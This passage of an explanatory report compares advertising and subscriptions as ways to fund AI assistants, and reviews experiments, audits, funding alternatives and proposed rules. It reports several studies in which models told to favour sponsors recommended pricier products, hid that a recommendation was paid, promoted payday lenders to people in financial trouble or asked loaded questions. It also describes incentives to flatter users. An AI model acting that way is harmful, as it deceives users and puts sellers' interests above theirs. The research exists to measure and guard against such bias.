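A flat fee also gives the developer a reason to discourage long conversations, since each extra message costs money and brings in none. The developer gains by limiting use, shortening the model's reasoning or switching to a cheaper model. Subscribers can easily see limits on use, but they are much less likely to notice that the assistant thought about a question for five seconds instead of thirty. Publishing which model answered and how much reasoning it did would help them notice.

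The wish to sell upgrades could also bias an assistant. When people on ChatGPT's free plan without ads reach a limit, OpenAI may offer them two buttons, "Upgrade" and "Show ads". This offer is at least open. It would be worse if the assistant gave thin answers about sleep, for example, and hinted that a more expensive plan would do better. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main promise clearly forbids that. OpenAI's answer independence rule concerns ads, and Anthropic's promise covers advertisers and third-party product placements, not its own products.

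A developer that depends on subscriptions and business contracts also tends to build what its highest-paying customers want. For Anthropic, that gives programming priority over advice on insomnia. Claude's free users have even less influence because they have no subscription to cancel.

### Which pressures come only from advertising

| Pressure | Advertising | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one seller over another | Strong | Only with commissions or the developer's own products |
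| Turn conversations towards purchases | Strong | Weak, apart from upgrades |
| Make conversations longer | Yes, if enough messages carry ads | No, since extra use costs money |
| Bring people back | Yes | Yes, to prevent cancellations |
| Flatter, or encourage dependence | Yes | Yes |
| Collect personal details | Yes, to choose ads | Some, since a long memory makes leaving harder |
| Spend less computing on each answer | Yes | Yes, especially for heavy users |
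| Serve richer people better | Yes, because they buy more | Yes, because they pay more |

Any profit motive creates most of these pressures. Advertising differs in that someone outside the conversation pays when the user makes a particular choice. A commission on sales has the same effect, even if the assistant never displays an ad.

The two kinds of income also differ in how much a developer risks by misleading a user. Biasing an answer pays when

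g > p × L

where g is the extra income from the biased answer, p is the chance that the user notices and leaves, and L is the income lost if they do. Take a bias that earns $3, the price of a cheap click. A free user who brings in $2.50 a year for four years is worth $10, so the bias pays unless the chance of losing that person is at least 30%. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for the same period is worth $960, and a chance of just over 0.3% is enough to make the bias unprofitable. The sum leaves out the cost of serving each person and the damage to the company's reputation, but it shows why subscribers are better protected against a quick sale.

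Subscribers aren't better protected against flattery. A flattered user may never notice, or may notice and stay longer. In those cases, there is almost no chance that flattery will drive the user away, and the company has more reason to flatter a subscriber who is worth more to it.

### The strong claim and the weaker one

The incentives created by advertising income don't establish that it always corrupts an assistant. Some critics hold that it does, but this would be true only if no company that sells ads could block every route from income to behaviour, and if the effect were large enough to matter. A developer could choose ads from the current conversation alone, keep revenue figures from the people who train and select models, and let outsiders check. It would still want advertisers' money, but that desire would have no obvious way to influence the answers. If the desire itself counts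 as corruption, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help users judge the advice they get.

The weaker claim is that advertising adds a pressure that needs safeguards. It requires only that ads reward some behaviour that is bad for users, beyond what the developer's other income already rewards, and that good intentions might not always be enough to prevent that behaviour. Payment per click meets the first condition, and the history of Google's ad labels makes the second easy to believe. OpenAI in effect accepts this claim, since it wrote rules to contain the pressure.

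Anthropic's case against ads requires more than the weaker claim but less than the strong one. It depends either on the prediction that safeguards will weaken as revenue grows, or on the judgement that maintaining them isn't worth the trouble for a company with other income. Hitzig makes the same prediction but concludes that OpenAI could keep ads if people outside its control could enforce the rules.

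Moving from the weaker claim to a preference for subscriptions also requires comparing the sizes of the biases, which can't be determined from incentives alone. An ad-funded assistant that mentions mattresses slightly too often might do less harm than a subscription assistant that tells everyone who can't sleep that they are already doing everything right.

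## What experiments show about assistants that carry advertising

In most experiments on advertising in assistants, researchers instruct a model to favour a sponsor, but OpenAI says ChatGPT writes its answers without access to the labelled ads below them. The experiments therefore measure what would happen if a developer broke that rule or never had one, and they can't show whether OpenAI follows it.

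### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions told the model that the site had deals with certain airlines and encouraged it to prioritize their flights, but did not order it to. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the results. They looked for seven ways in which a model could put the company ahead of the customer:

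- recommending a more expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one
- interrupting a purchase the customer has already decided on
- describing the sponsor's product in more flattering terms
- not mentioning that a recommendation is sponsored
- leaving out an unfavourable fact, such as the price
- sending the customer to a paid service for something the model could do itself
- recommending a sponsored service that is likely to harm the customer

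In the main test, the customer could choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The results for four of the best-known models on this and three other tests are below.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
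| Raised a sponsored flight without saying it was sponsored | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Advertised a study service while solving a maths problem | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

None of the four models did well on every test. Claude almost never suggested the payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to say that the flight was sponsored. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study service, but it often recommended the lender, despite instructions to promote lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

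The models favoured sponsors through what they emphasized and omitted, which a customer would find harder to catch than a false statement. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

The exact percentages need some caution because Wu and colleagues sometimes give two different figures for the same result. For example, when poorer customers had asked to book another airline, Claude brought up the sponsored flight 28% of the time in the paper's text but at least 56% in its table. Developers have also since replaced all four models.

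Models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The size of the site's commission affected their recommendations much less. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its recommendation rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The models seem to have gone along with a suggestion unless the customer obviously couldn't afford it, rather than calculating the site's profit.

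Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually reduced the bias, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The important finding for the loyalty argument is that a developer can bias an assistant's answers by adding a sentence to its instructions, without retraining the model or building an auction into it. A travel site or shop that builds its assistant on another company's model can add that sentence too, whatever that company has promised about its own product.

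### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. They also tried adding a short request to the customer's message.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
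| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request combined a table with an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without the table. Maier and colleagues never tested a table on its own.

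The flight test also makes the problem unusually easy for the customer. The flights differed mainly in price, so picking the cheapest was a good rule, but it would be a poor one for choosing a lawyer or a mattress. The model received both flights and only had to choose between them. When someone asks an open question, the assistant decides which products to mention, and even a comparison table could leave out the best one.

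The results were worse for harmful products. When told to promote payday lenders to a person in financial trouble, the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues didn't test the customer requests in this scenario, so it is unknown whether they would have helped. They argue that someone in financial trouble can't easily shop around, so the model's safety training is the main protection.

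The count is somewhat rough because it relied on a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be close to 10%. The promotion rate would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

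Both teams used a language model to classify most of the other replies, and the choice of model greatly affected the results. With no added request, 47%, 65% or 71% of the ten open models' replies contained a sponsored recommendation, depending on which of three models classified them. Adding the request for a table and the cheapest flight cut the rate to below 2% under all three classifiers.

### Assistants that come across other companies' ads

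An assistant can also encounter ads that its developer has nothing to do with. In *CAVEAT* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, buy products from a simulated shop without telling it to help the shop. The model always bought the product that best met the request when there was no sponsored placement, but did so only 63.3% of the time when there was. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, the model went from never buying it to buying it in 48 of 60 trials.

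According to a review of earlier work in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), other experiments found that a "Sponsored" label makes an agent *less* likely to choose a product. These results are compatible, because a sponsored slot usually combines the label with a prominent position, which may increase the chance of selection by more than the label reduces it. Wadi and Ma (2026) found that the label deterred agents less when they were told they served a booking platform instead of the shopper.

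Paid recommendations can reach an assistant through its tools as well. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting to outside services such as a shop's catalogue. Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 publicly accessible services in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and about two thirds of the links had hidden destinations.

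These ads are rare, and the researchers measured only what the services sent, so they don't show what any assistant then told its user. But any assistant that connects to such services, including Claude, could pass on their ads. Even if Anthropic keeps its promise not to sell ads, Claude could repeat a recommendation from a shop's tool without detecting that it was paid for.

### How sponsored recommendations change what people choose

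Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how promoting sponsored books affects people's choices in two experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each person picked a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

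| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

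A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Most people noticed none, and even among those who used the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias.

Moving from search to chat made little difference on its own, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could easily be chance. The large effect appeared only when the model's replies included arguments for the sponsored books. This somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answer. However, the neutral chatbot isn't closely comparable to ChatGPT, because it put unlabelled sponsored books among its own recommendations.

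Labelling sponsored recommendations roughly doubled the detection score, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. People who see a label learn that someone paid for the recommendation, but not what the chatbot would have recommended otherwise. So if a developer let sponsors influence its assistant's answers, labels would probably not undo much of the effect.

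Salvi and colleagues then offered people a choice between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and the differences were not significant. People the chatbot had persuaded apparently valued their books about as much as everyone else did.

This is the best evidence against assuming that a sponsored choice is a bad one. However, with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good on average as the others and cost the reader nothing. Real advertisers decide for themselves whether to advertise, and the ones that can pay most for a customer are often those with the highest margins, with payday lenders as the extreme case.

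After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that many of them had not understood what the labels meant.

### Steering through the questions an assistant asks

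An assistant can favour a sponsor even when its recommendation follows from what the user said. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model asked a simulated shopper a single question, and another then recommended one of two products without knowing which was sponsored.

In one of Li's examples, a pair of headphones is excellent on one feature and mediocre on comfort. The sponsored pair is the reverse, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares most about the first feature, which the question leaves out, but prefers comfort to battery life truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks the sponsored pair, which is worth 0.525 to this shopper on Li's scale, compared with 0.760 for the other pair. Another shopper, who cares most about comfort, gives the same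 answer and gets the right headphones, so the two conversations look the same to anyone reading them.

Li compared three ways of instructing the model that asked the questions, on 40 test cases:

- With a neutral instruction to ask something useful, shoppers ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time.
- When Li told the model that the platform benefited from one product, but that it should remain helpful, the figure was still 40%.
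- When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers were worse off and none was better off.

The middle result is encouraging because it suggests that information that its owner would profit isn't enough to make a model write loaded questions. In the flight tests, by contrast, a mild suggestion was often enough. But Li used one newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and asked it for a question instead of a recommendation, and either change could explain the different result.

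The shoppers and their preferences were invented, and all the products followed the same simple template, so the experiment shows that this kind of steering can work, but not how often it would happen or how much it would harm real people. It also suggests that an auditor who looks only at the final answers could miss the bias. In 20 of the cases with loaded questions, Li had another model judge whether the recommendation fitted the conversation. It approved all 20, including five in which the shopper had clearly done worse. A separate check on whether the question had covered the main trade-off flagged all 20, so an auditor who also looks at the questions might catch the bias.

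### What people say about ads and what they do

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its answers. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, many users failed to recognize the ads, in some cases even when the answer disclosed them. Once the ads were pointed out, people called them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. Including the ads lowered the model's performance on some standard tests by only about 2%, so a developer would learn little from such tests about the damage to trust.

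Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare versions of the same answer with the same short ad placed before it, early in it, late in it or after it. They ran every comparison with and without a "Sponsored" label, collecting 18,576 judgments on 258 conversations. Labelling an ad made people more likely to prefer it at the end, which is roughly where ChatGPT's ads are. People also tended to like an answer less when its ad was easier to notice.

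That last finding is a problem for any developer that judges ads by user satisfaction. If people rate an answer higher when they notice the ad less, a developer that follows the ratings will gradually make its ads harder to notice. Google's ad labels became fainter over several years through small design changes, and following user ratings could have the same effect on an assistant's ads without anyone intending to mislead.

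Users also have to decide whether to believe the companies' promises about ads. The research firm Forrester argued in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* that Altman's change of mind gives people little reason to believe OpenAI won't change its position again, and that Anthropic could just as easily drop its ad-free promise once it has enough users.

Even so, many people say they would accept ads for a better free service. In the experiment where Americans imagined choosing between three ChatGPT plans, about 70% picked the free one with ads and the latest model. Usage since the launch also suggests that people accept ads, as ChatGPT had about 30% more weekly users in October 2026 than in February, when the ads began.

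Neither the experiment nor the growth shows that people trust the answers as much as before. Someone can find an assistant less trustworthy and still use it because it is free and familiar. The weekly total also includes hundreds of millions of people who saw no ads, since the ads ran only in the United States at first. OpenAI could measure the effect of ads better by randomly assigning free users to see them or not, then comparing how often each group came back and what it used ChatGPT for. If people who saw ads stopped asking about their debts or their marriages, for example, the weekly total might not change at all.

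The number of free users who accept fewer messages to avoid ads would also be informative, since they actually give up messages rather than making a hypothetical choice.

### What outsiders have learned from live ChatGPT ads

No independent researcher appears to have tested whether ChatGPT's answers change when ads are present. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Emma Lurie and colleagues, and it mainly studied who saw which ads.

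Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts designed to look poorer were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of income, which implies odds about 2.7 times as high for an account with $50,000 less income. The study doesn't explain why. Advertisers might have targeted poorer neighbourhoods, or wealthier audiences might have been too expensive for the businesses buying ads. The result complicates the expectation that advertisers mostly pursue the rich, although showing someone more ads doesn't necessarily bring in more money.

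Marketing companies have also published evidence. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that the advertiser was missing from the answer's cited sources in 96.37% of cases. Search Engine Land took this as a sign that ads and answers are largely separate, and it counts against the crudest kind of bias, in which buying an ad also buys a place in the answer. But an answer can recommend a company without citing its website. There is also no baseline for comparison. The remaining 3.63% would suggest serious bias if the same companies would have been cited in 2% of the answers without advertising, but not if they would have been cited in 5%.

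Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* argues the opposite. The marketing agency noticed that the brands and sources in ChatGPT's answers began to change on 1 December 2025, and called the timing a "smoking gun". This is weak evidence, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate advertising from everything else that changed. OpenAI declared its "code red" that same week and was changing ChatGPT for many reasons that winter, and no ads appeared until February.

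### How to test whether ads influence the answers

A good test would compare answers from accounts that differ only in whether they carry ads. The Free plan's ad opt-out makes this possible without comparing free users with subscribers, who get a different model.

1. Researchers create a large number of Free accounts with the same country, settings and history, and turn ads off on a random half. Each account has to stay well below its message limit, because the accounts without ads have a lower one.
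2. They send the same questions to both groups at the same time. Some questions are about products that companies are currently advertising, some could lead to a purchase but needn't, such as the question about trouble sleeping, and some have nothing to do with buying.
3. They remove the ads from the saved conversations and record whether each answer names the advertiser, how early and how favourably, whether it mentions anything to buy, and which questions it asks in return.
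4. They compare the two groups, and also compare accounts *within* each group.

The comparison within groups is needed to measure ordinary variation, because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Only a larger difference between the groups would count as evidence. A 2013 study of Google, cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, used a similar control and found that personalization affected 11.7% of search results. If the test uses longer conversations, AI agents can play the users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that an agent's own biases should cancel out when the same simulated person appears on both sides of the comparison.

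People should do any grading that requires judgment, without knowing which account an answer came from. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models as judges, and even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places.

A large bias would be easy to find. If an advertiser's name normally appears in 10% of answers, researchers would need about 700 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000 from each, and more if many of the answers came from repeated questions. That is still far fewer than the 127,000 conversations in Lurie and colleagues' audit, so the amount of data needed doesn't explain why nobody has published such a test.

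A cooperative advertiser could strengthen the test by running its campaign only in randomly chosen weeks. If ChatGPT named the company more often in those weeks, but only on accounts that showed ads, information about the ads would be reaching the model as it answered. If the increase also appeared on accounts without ads, the campaign might be affecting answers through some shared system, or by prompting discussion of the company on websites that ChatGPT searches.

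None of this would catch a bias from training or model selection, which would affect both groups alike. Testing for that requires OpenAI's help. An outside auditor could review past cases where OpenAI chose between two versions of a model that users had rated about equally, and count how often it picked the one that mentioned more things to buy. If advertising had no influence, that should happen about half the time. Picking that version 10 or more times out of 12 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, and would justify asking which figures the staff saw when they chose.

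Researchers could test Anthropic's claim about its incentives in a similar way. They could send the same questions to Claude's free and paid plans, using the same model where both offer it, and check whether the free answers are less thorough or mention upgrading more often.

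## Other ways to fund free access, and limits on advertising

The last claim in the access argument is that no other source of money would fund free use as well as advertising does. Serving about 1.1 billion free ChatGPT users at $5 to $6.50 each costs $5.5 billion to $7.2 billion a year, while OpenAI's ads were earning at an annual rate of $2 billion to $3 billion in December. An alternative could therefore match advertising by raising $2 billion to $3 billion a year, which is less than the full cost, though it would have to raise more as ad revenue grows.

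### A charge on business customers

Business contracts and subscriptions already pay for Claude's free plan. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. A year of profit at that rate would pay for 600 to 780 million free users, far more users than Claude has, if each cost as much as a free ChatGPT user. But Anthropic's margin fell in the next quarter, and the company has never committed to a minimum free allowance, so it could cut free access whenever money or chips run short.

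Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI over ads, proposed a more explicit subsidy in the essay that DT Next reprinted. Businesses that use AI at scale for high-value work that employees once did would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Her example is a real-estate platform that uses AI to generate listings and valuation reports. She modelled the idea on the US universal service fund, which telecom companies pay into so that rural and low-income households can afford phone and broadband service. Many states also add a charge to electricity bills to help poorer customers.

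Hitzig gave no rate, but the earlier figures allow a rough calculation:

surcharge rate = free users × cost per user ÷ income that the surcharge applies to

OpenAI's non-advertising income runs at about $47 billion a year. The share that comes from businesses is uncertain, so the table uses two possible values.

| Who pays | Income charged | Rate to replace the ads | Rate to cover all free use |
|---|---|---|---|
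| Subscribers and businesses | $47 billion | 4–6% | 12–15% |
| Businesses only, at half of that income | $23.5 billion | 9–13% | 23–30% |
| Businesses only, at a third of it | $15.7 billion | 13–19% | 35–46% |

Replacing the revenue from ads looks manageable. Making businesses pay for all free use would be much harder, although the prices they already pay cover some of it.

A business facing a 25% surcharge could switch to a developer that doesn't impose one, so the law would probably have to require every developer to impose it. Even then, a company could avoid the surcharge by running a freely available model on its own machines. The telephone fund has had a similar problem. By 2025 its rate had passed 30% of the revenue it applies to, largely because spending had moved from phone calls to services outside the charge.

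Defining which work counts would also be hard. If the test is whether employees used to do the job, an old estate agency would pay for its AI-written listings, but a new one that never employed a writer would not.

A national fund would cost much less. If a tenth of ChatGPT's free users live in the United States and Canada, serving them costs $550 million to $715 million a year, or 2% to 3% of business income in the table's middle row. But the fund wouldn't help people in Malawi, and North Americans are the free users whose ads probably already cover the cost of serving them.

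### Governments and schools

A government or university can buy access in bulk for people who would not buy it themselves. The California State University system agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to give roughly half a million students and staff the education version of ChatGPT. That is about $23 a person a year, compared with $240 for ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI says the education plan has no ads. Estonia made an agreement with OpenAI the same year for upper secondary pupils, and Anthropic has begun national education pilots with several governments.

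At California's price, access for a million pupils would cost $23 million a year. A rich country could afford that easily. In Malawi, $23 is almost 4% of an average annual income, so the government would need a lower price or foreign aid. If a developer charged only the $5 to $6.50 that an average free user costs, the total would be at most $6.5 million.

The main advantage of public funding over ads is that it can reach people who are of little interest to advertisers. However, school programmes leave out most adults, and pupils may lose access when they graduate or when a budget is cut.

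A government that pays for an assistant may also care how it answers questions about the government. The loyalty argument applies to any outsider who pays for the answers, so a public contract would need terms that prevent the government from influencing answers and officials from reading pupils' conversations.

### Free years in India

Developers tested temporary free access on a large scale in India. In July 2025, Perplexity began offering a free year of its Pro plan to the 360 million customers of Airtel, the country's second-largest phone company. The plan normally costs about $200 a year, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026).

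*Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that Perplexity's monthly users in India rose from a previous peak of 2.6 million to 22 million. Perplexity stopped accepting new sign-ups in January 2026, and downloads fell by more than 90%. About 14 million people still used the app in July, and its revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases in India was about 60% higher than before sign-ups closed.

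These results may prove weaker than they look. Someone who signed up in January 2026 keeps the free plan until January 2027, so many of July's 14 million users had not yet had to decide whether to pay. 中财网 also cautions that it's impossible to tell from the revenue figures who chose to pay and who forgot to cancel. Revenue also started from a low base. India accounts for roughly 20% of downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1% of in-app purchases, according to PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*, so a download in India brings in about a twenty-fifth as much from in-app purchases as one elsewhere.

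OpenAI made its own offer on 4 November 2025, giving a free year of ChatGPT Go to anyone in India who signed up (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025). The plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). In August 2026, about ten weeks before the earliest free years ended, OpenAI announced ads for both Free and Go in India (Gupta, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, 2026). People who had signed up for a plan without ads were therefore due to get ads before they had paid anything.

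Some Go subscribers who tried to cancel got a much lower price. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes an offer of ₹99 a month that could appear after a subscriber complained about the price and named Gemini as the alternative. Excluding tax, ₹99 is about 88 cents. An average free user costs OpenAI 42 to 54 cents a month, so a basic plan at that price could pay for itself without ads if its users behaved like average free users and payment fees stayed low. OpenAI has a commercial reason not to offer the price to everyone, since people who now pay ₹399 would take it too.

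A phone company could also include an assistant in its ordinary plans permanently. At its peak, Perplexity had a monthly user count in India equal to about 6% of Airtel's eligible customers. If 6% of a phone company's customers used a basic assistant that cost as much to run as free ChatGPT, the company could cover the cost by adding about ₹3 a month to every customer's bill. Customers who never opened the assistant would pay for most of it, and the charge would rise as more people used it. The 2025 offers were temporary promotions designed to attract customers.

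### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, known as weights, so that other people can run the models. A charity, library or university could offer such an open-weight model for free without depending on the original developer's business, but it would still have to pay for inference. The Wikimedia Foundation spent $3.12 million on hosting in a year, which kept Wikipedia available to the whole world. At ChatGPT's cost per free user, the same amount would pay for only about half a million people. A smaller model with strict limits could serve several times as many, but donations on Wikipedia's scale wouldn't replace free ChatGPT.

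Running the model on the user's own device removes almost all of the developer's cost. If a laptop draws 50 watts for 30 seconds to write a reply and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar pays for about 16,000 replies. But a laptop with enough memory for a useful model can cost as much as an average Malawian earns in a year, and the models that fit on a cheap phone are much weaker. This option should improve quickly, since the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, but for now it mainly suits people who already own good hardware.

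Open weights don't guarantee that a model will serve the user's interests either. In the flight-booking tests, open-weight models often favoured the sponsored airline when their instructions encouraged it. Whoever runs the model writes those instructions. People can run a model themselves and write their own instructions, but if they use someone else's free service, they have to trust the operator, as they do with ChatGPT.

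### Why a developer might still prefer ads

Other funding sources are large enough to replace ChatGPT's current ad revenue, but they don't give the developer a reason to keep adding free users. With advertising, each additional user brings in some revenue. When other customers fund free access, each additional free user is a cost unless that person later subscribes, and a company trying to become profitable will be tempted to cut that cost.

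This is a good argument for advertising in rich countries, but it is weak in poor countries, where ads probably bring in only a fraction of what a free user costs. Ads therefore give OpenAI little reason to serve a pupil in Malawi. A school contract priced at cost would give it more reason to do so.

The claim that free access requires advertising also weakens as advertising revenue grows. OpenAI forecasts $100 billion a year in advertising revenue by 2030, at least 14 times what all its free users cost now. Unless the free service became far more generous, most of that money would pay for something else.

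### Limits that keep advertising

Developers or governments could also keep advertising and restrict it. Most of the proposals are at an early stage.

| Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cap on the number of ads | Exists for television in the European Union; for assistants, Ji and colleagues have modelled it |
| Ads only for people who ask for them | Anthropic accepts that this might avoid some problems; ChatGPT's ads are on by default |
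| Free use without ads, with lower limits | Available on ChatGPT Free since February |
| No ads for minors | OpenAI's own policy; a bill has passed a US Senate committee |
| Oversight board with binding powers | Proposed by Hitzig |
| Trust or cooperative that controls users' data | Proposed by Hitzig; a Swiss cooperative does this for health data |

#### Caps, opt-in ads and the ad-free free option

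A cap on the number of ads could preserve most of the revenue. At the spring's prices, two to eight ad views a week would cover the cost of serving an average free user, so a limit of one a day would still let ads pay for most or all of it. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a moderate cap can serve users better than either unlimited ads or a ban. But in practice, a developer that can show fewer ads has more reason to make each one valuable, by using more personal information or showing it when the user is closer to buying something. A cap also does not prevent biased answers.

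Showing ads only to people who ask for them would address more of the loyalty argument. Someone looking for running shoes could press a button to see offers, and conversations about sleep or debt would stay free of ads. OpenAI would lose many ad views, but it might keep much of the revenue, because advertisers most want to reach people who ask for offers. But if accepting ads doubled a person's usage allowance, those who couldn't afford a subscription would have little choice.

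ChatGPT's current opt-out has that problem to some extent, since free users get fewer messages if they turn off ads. OpenAI described the opt-out as an option for the Free tier, so paying Go subscribers who want no ads have to pay more for Plus or go back to the free plan.

Even people who keep ads on may give the assistant less information. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% expected to be less willing to use personalization once ads arrived. A rule that ads can use only the current conversation might reassure them, but a cap on the number of ads wouldn't.

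#### The ban on ads for minors

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026, after questioning seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards. His August version, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), would ban companies from advertising through a chatbot to anyone they know is under 18. A company would count as knowing a user's age if objective circumstances made it clear enough.

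The bill would cover more than labelled ads. It would bar companies from designing chatbots that recommend a product to a minor if a financial connection with the seller "materially affected" the recommendation's weight or credibility. That would rule out paid placements inside answers, and probably recommendations shaped by a sales commission, which OpenAI's rule on ads and Anthropic's promise don't clearly cover.

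Several other provisions deal with the routes by which advertising could bias an assistant:

- Companies could not reward minors for using a chatbot often, or send them most kinds of notification.
- They could not profile minors or train models on their data, except to find and fix safety risks.
- An answer could draw only on what the minor had disclosed in the current session, which would end after 12 hours without a message or three days in total. A parent could allow longer sessions, of up to 30 days.
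- Employees who reported violations would have legal protection against retaliation.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill on 5 August, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The committee removed individuals' right to sue companies from the bill, leaving enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, still supports the bill. The bill has not become law, and the House has already passed a different package on children's online safety, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

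The digital-rights group EFF opposes the bill. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, argues that special rules for children would require companies to collect more data. To treat minors differently, a company has to estimate every user's age. OpenAI already does this from the way people use ChatGPT, so the bill's effect on privacy would depend partly on whether companies found such estimates good enough or began asking for identity documents.

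The ban should have little effect on OpenAI, which already keeps ads away from accounts it believes belong to minors. But it would make this policy a legal requirement that OpenAI couldn't drop on its own, and it would apply to competitors too.

#### Independent oversight and data trusts

Hitzig's second proposal would allow advertising but take some decisions away from the company. A board of independent experts and users' representatives would have binding authority over which conversations can influence ads, what counts as a major change of policy, and what the company has to tell users. Such a board could have reviewed OpenAI's decision in April to stop blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice. OpenAI currently writes and enforces those rules itself.

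There are partial precedents. German law gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and Meta has to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on what users may post, although critics doubt how much that board achieves. Overseeing ads in an assistant would be harder than reviewing posts, because a bias could enter when staff choose between versions of a model. A board overseeing ads would need to see the test results and revenue figures those staff had seen, as well as the company's written policies.

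Hitzig also suggested giving control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that encrypts its members' health records and lets each member choose which research projects may use them. Members set the rules at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews each research request.

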